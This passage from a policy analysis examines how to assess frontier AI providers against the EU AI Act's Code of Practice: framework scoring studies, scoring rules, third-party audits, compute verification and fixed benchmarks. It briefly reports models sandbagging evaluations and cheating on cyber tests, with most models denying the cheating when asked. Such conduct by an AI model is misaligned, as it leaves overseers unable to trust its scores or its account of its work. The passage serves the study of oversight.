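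The comparison also paraphrases the Code, and its version of Measure 4.1 is stricter than the original. It requires clear and measurable thresholds for every identified risk, whereas the Code allows other criteria for risks outside the four specified risks. A reader who used the paraphrase to assess companies could judge one non-compliant for something the Code permits.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale ran from 0%, for no mention of a criterion, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

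The results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could make up much of the shortfall. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer, a role much like one in the Code, was zero.

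These scores measure written commitments, so a company could score well and then break its promises, and a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly. The criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but Stelling and colleagues leave it to future work to match them to the Code.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators and a panel of seven experts. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks, including testing, current harms and whistleblowing. The panel saw how the indicators relate to the Code and to American state laws, but only as background. The table shows six of the companies:

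| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, FLI | Overall grade, FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | No | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not assessed | F | F |

Meta didn't sign the Code but did better in FLI's assessment than two companies that did. This result doesn't show that Meta complies with Article 55 or that Mistral doesn't. Mistral has no public framework, but the Code requires providers to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. FLI also had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely publish that information.

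Assessments also depend on which documents they cover. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. FLI included both, and found two exploratory tiers for harmful manipulation in the Frontier Compliance Framework. For OpenAI, FLI's framework tables used the Preparedness Framework from April 2025, although OpenAI had published a newer framework, written partly for the Code, in May 2026.

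The weighting can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by about 33% to 29%, and the Emirati company G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Signing the Code seems to make little difference to general transparency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories averaged 27.6, and those from non-signatories averaged 26.3. Signatories scored higher on information about use and deployment but lower on training data and on computing power and energy, perhaps because more of the non-signatories' models had open weights. The study is weak evidence about the Safety and Security chapter, which mostly concerns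 what companies send to the AI Office.

According to SecurityBrief UK, the organisation Aithos tested the behaviour of frontier models against a set of legal provisions, including Article 5's bans on certain AI practices. A majority of the models violated each provision, though not necessarily the same models each time. These results are worrying for companies that build products on those models, but they don't establish that the models' providers breached Article 55.

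### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a researcher checks whether a provider has carried out ten of the Code's measures. Public evidence shows that it has carried out six. For three others, the only evidence is the provider's own assertion, and there is no sign of the tenth.

| Rule for the three assertions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what the evidence shows | 6 out of 10 | 60% |
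| Give half credit for an assertion | 7.5 out of 10 | 75% |
| Leave assertions out | 6 out of 7 | 86% |
| Accept assertions as true | 9 out of 10 | 90% |

A headline could truthfully report any of these figures. The strict rule suits a reader who wants to know how much the public can verify. Accepting the provider's assertions gives the highest score it could deserve, assuming it has not taken the missing measure. If its confidential Model Report contains evidence of that measure, even 90% is too low.

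None of the scores shows which measure is missing. Leaving out a public summary of the Framework may have little effect on safety, but a provider that leaves out the estimate for loss of control has failed to assess one of the four compulsory risks, and a score of 90% would then be badly misleading. Article 55 doesn't set a passing score, so a provider can't make up for a missing risk assessment by keeping good records.

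A provider can also raise a single score by making only the easiest improvements. This provider could go from 60% to 90% under the strict rule by publishing evidence for the three measures it only asserts, perhaps an organisation chart, a retention policy and some sample transcripts, without doing anything about the missing measure. The researcher would do better to report "six shown, three asserted, one absent" and name the measures in each group.

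### Third-party audits

The most direct way to avoid relying on companies' own accounts is to let someone else examine the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors assess developers' systems and practices against relevant standards and verify the developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would need secure access to non-public information for both tasks.

Auditing a company goes beyond the outside testing that the Code already requires. An evaluator tests what the model can do, while an auditor could also read internal emails, such as those showing disagreements over the launch date. The Code mentions outside auditors as a possible source of assurance, but only "if available" and "as appropriate", so a signatory may have outsiders test its model without anyone auditing the company.

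Before the Code existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits of models before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, so its results don't account for much of what could go wrong with an audit. They are also a limited guide to how audits would work inside a company, because only 7.9% of the respondents, about six people, came from industry.

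Limited access to models is the main practical obstacle to judging compliance. A paper by the Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that outside evaluators can typically only send requests to a model and read its answers, without seeing its internal activity or weights. It cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". An auditor with the same access couldn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

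An auditor with proper access could establish whether the provider ran the tests it reported, left out bad results or overruled its risk officer, but not whether €75 million is a defensible limit. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays might also avoid raising that question. The AI Office could reduce this problem by approving the auditors or receiving their full reports directly.

### Verifying compute and test results

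The open letter that Uuk summarises calls for checks on companies' claims about computing power and test results. Both are good places to start because another party can measure them.

If a provider reported training a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, but records from its data centre showed 1.2 × 10^25, officials would know that the model had crossed the Act's threshold and that the provider should have notified the Commission. They could not tell from those records whether the model was dangerous. A distilled model could have accurate compute records, stay below the threshold and still be capable of a serious cyber-attack.

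If officials repeat the hospital test and the model again gets into about 15% of the networks, they can be fairly confident that the provider reported its result honestly. But both teams may have used the same unrealistic networks, in which case the result could misstate the risk. Verification is therefore more valuable when officials also run some tests of their own design.

California's frontier AI law also combines companies' disclosures with government checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach because companies have much of the technical expertise and governments need better evidence before they write further rules. It acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and get enough information about serious incidents. The EU faces similar difficulties, although the AI Office has stronger formal powers.

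### A public list of value judgements

In developing a model, a provider makes dozens of choices that look technical but involve values, such as how to score refusals or how much loss of monitorability to accept. Audits and repeated tests wouldn't necessarily reveal these choices. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which they arise, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principles, but the list wouldn't prescribe the answers.

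A common list would help, for example, when providers score refusals differently. If one counts a refusal as a failure and another counts it as a success, they could report the same capability for very different models. Signatories already have to describe their scoring in the Model Report, but an official may have to search several long documents to find the difference. With a common list, the official could compare the two answers directly and ask the provider with the unusual method to explain it.

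The list wouldn't show whether a provider had followed its stated principles, so someone would still have to look at the tests. It could also miss new kinds of choices, and providers might answer every item with the same cautious paragraph written by their lawyers. Even so, it seems worthwhile, because the first version could be drawn up from public documents and would help a small office decide what to investigate. Martino Lena suggests including it in the next revision of the Code.

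### Technical standards

Standards could make the documents easier to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most existing formats for documenting AI poorly suit the needs of particular fields. It also notes that no one has yet worked out what information is necessary and sufficient for deciding on safeguards, a problem that comes before designing any template.

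In the hospital example, a standard might require every provider to report the number of attempts, the tools the model had, whether anyone was defending the network and how the evaluators counted refusals. Officials could then see that one provider's 15% came from undefended networks and another's from defended ones, but they still wouldn't know whether either provider had reported truthfully.

A harmonised standard would also help answer the legal question of whether a provider has complied with the Act, because it would carry a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. That presumption would make mistakes in the standard more serious. If the standard required too little, the AI Office would find it harder to act against a provider whose model was dangerous but whose documents met the standard.

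### The case against fixed metrics

The Code does not have a set of tests with a pass mark. A pass mark would let officials apply the same rule to every company, and a provider would know before release whether it had passed, but it can go out of date within months. If the AI Office had chosen a hacking test in 2025 on which the best models scored 20%, models might now score close to 100%, and the test could no longer distinguish a very capable model from a dangerous one.

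Providers would also have a strong incentive to train their models for the test. Even without such training, models sometimes cheat. The UK's AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. A score may therefore be wrong even when the provider has reported it honestly.

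Testing for a risk can also rely almost entirely on one test. In the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined, a question set called BBQ made up 96.4% of the testing for bias. If BBQ misses a form of bias, nearly every published result misses it too. Martino Lena thinks it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes this fast.

Without any common measures, each provider could choose the test that suited it best. Stelling and colleagues sensibly keep their method fixed so that readers can see whether companies' commitments get stronger or weaker over time. The AI Office could likewise fix what providers have to report but keep changing the tests, holding some back from providers and replacing them once models start to score highly. It could also treat a good result as a reason to look at the rest of the evidence.
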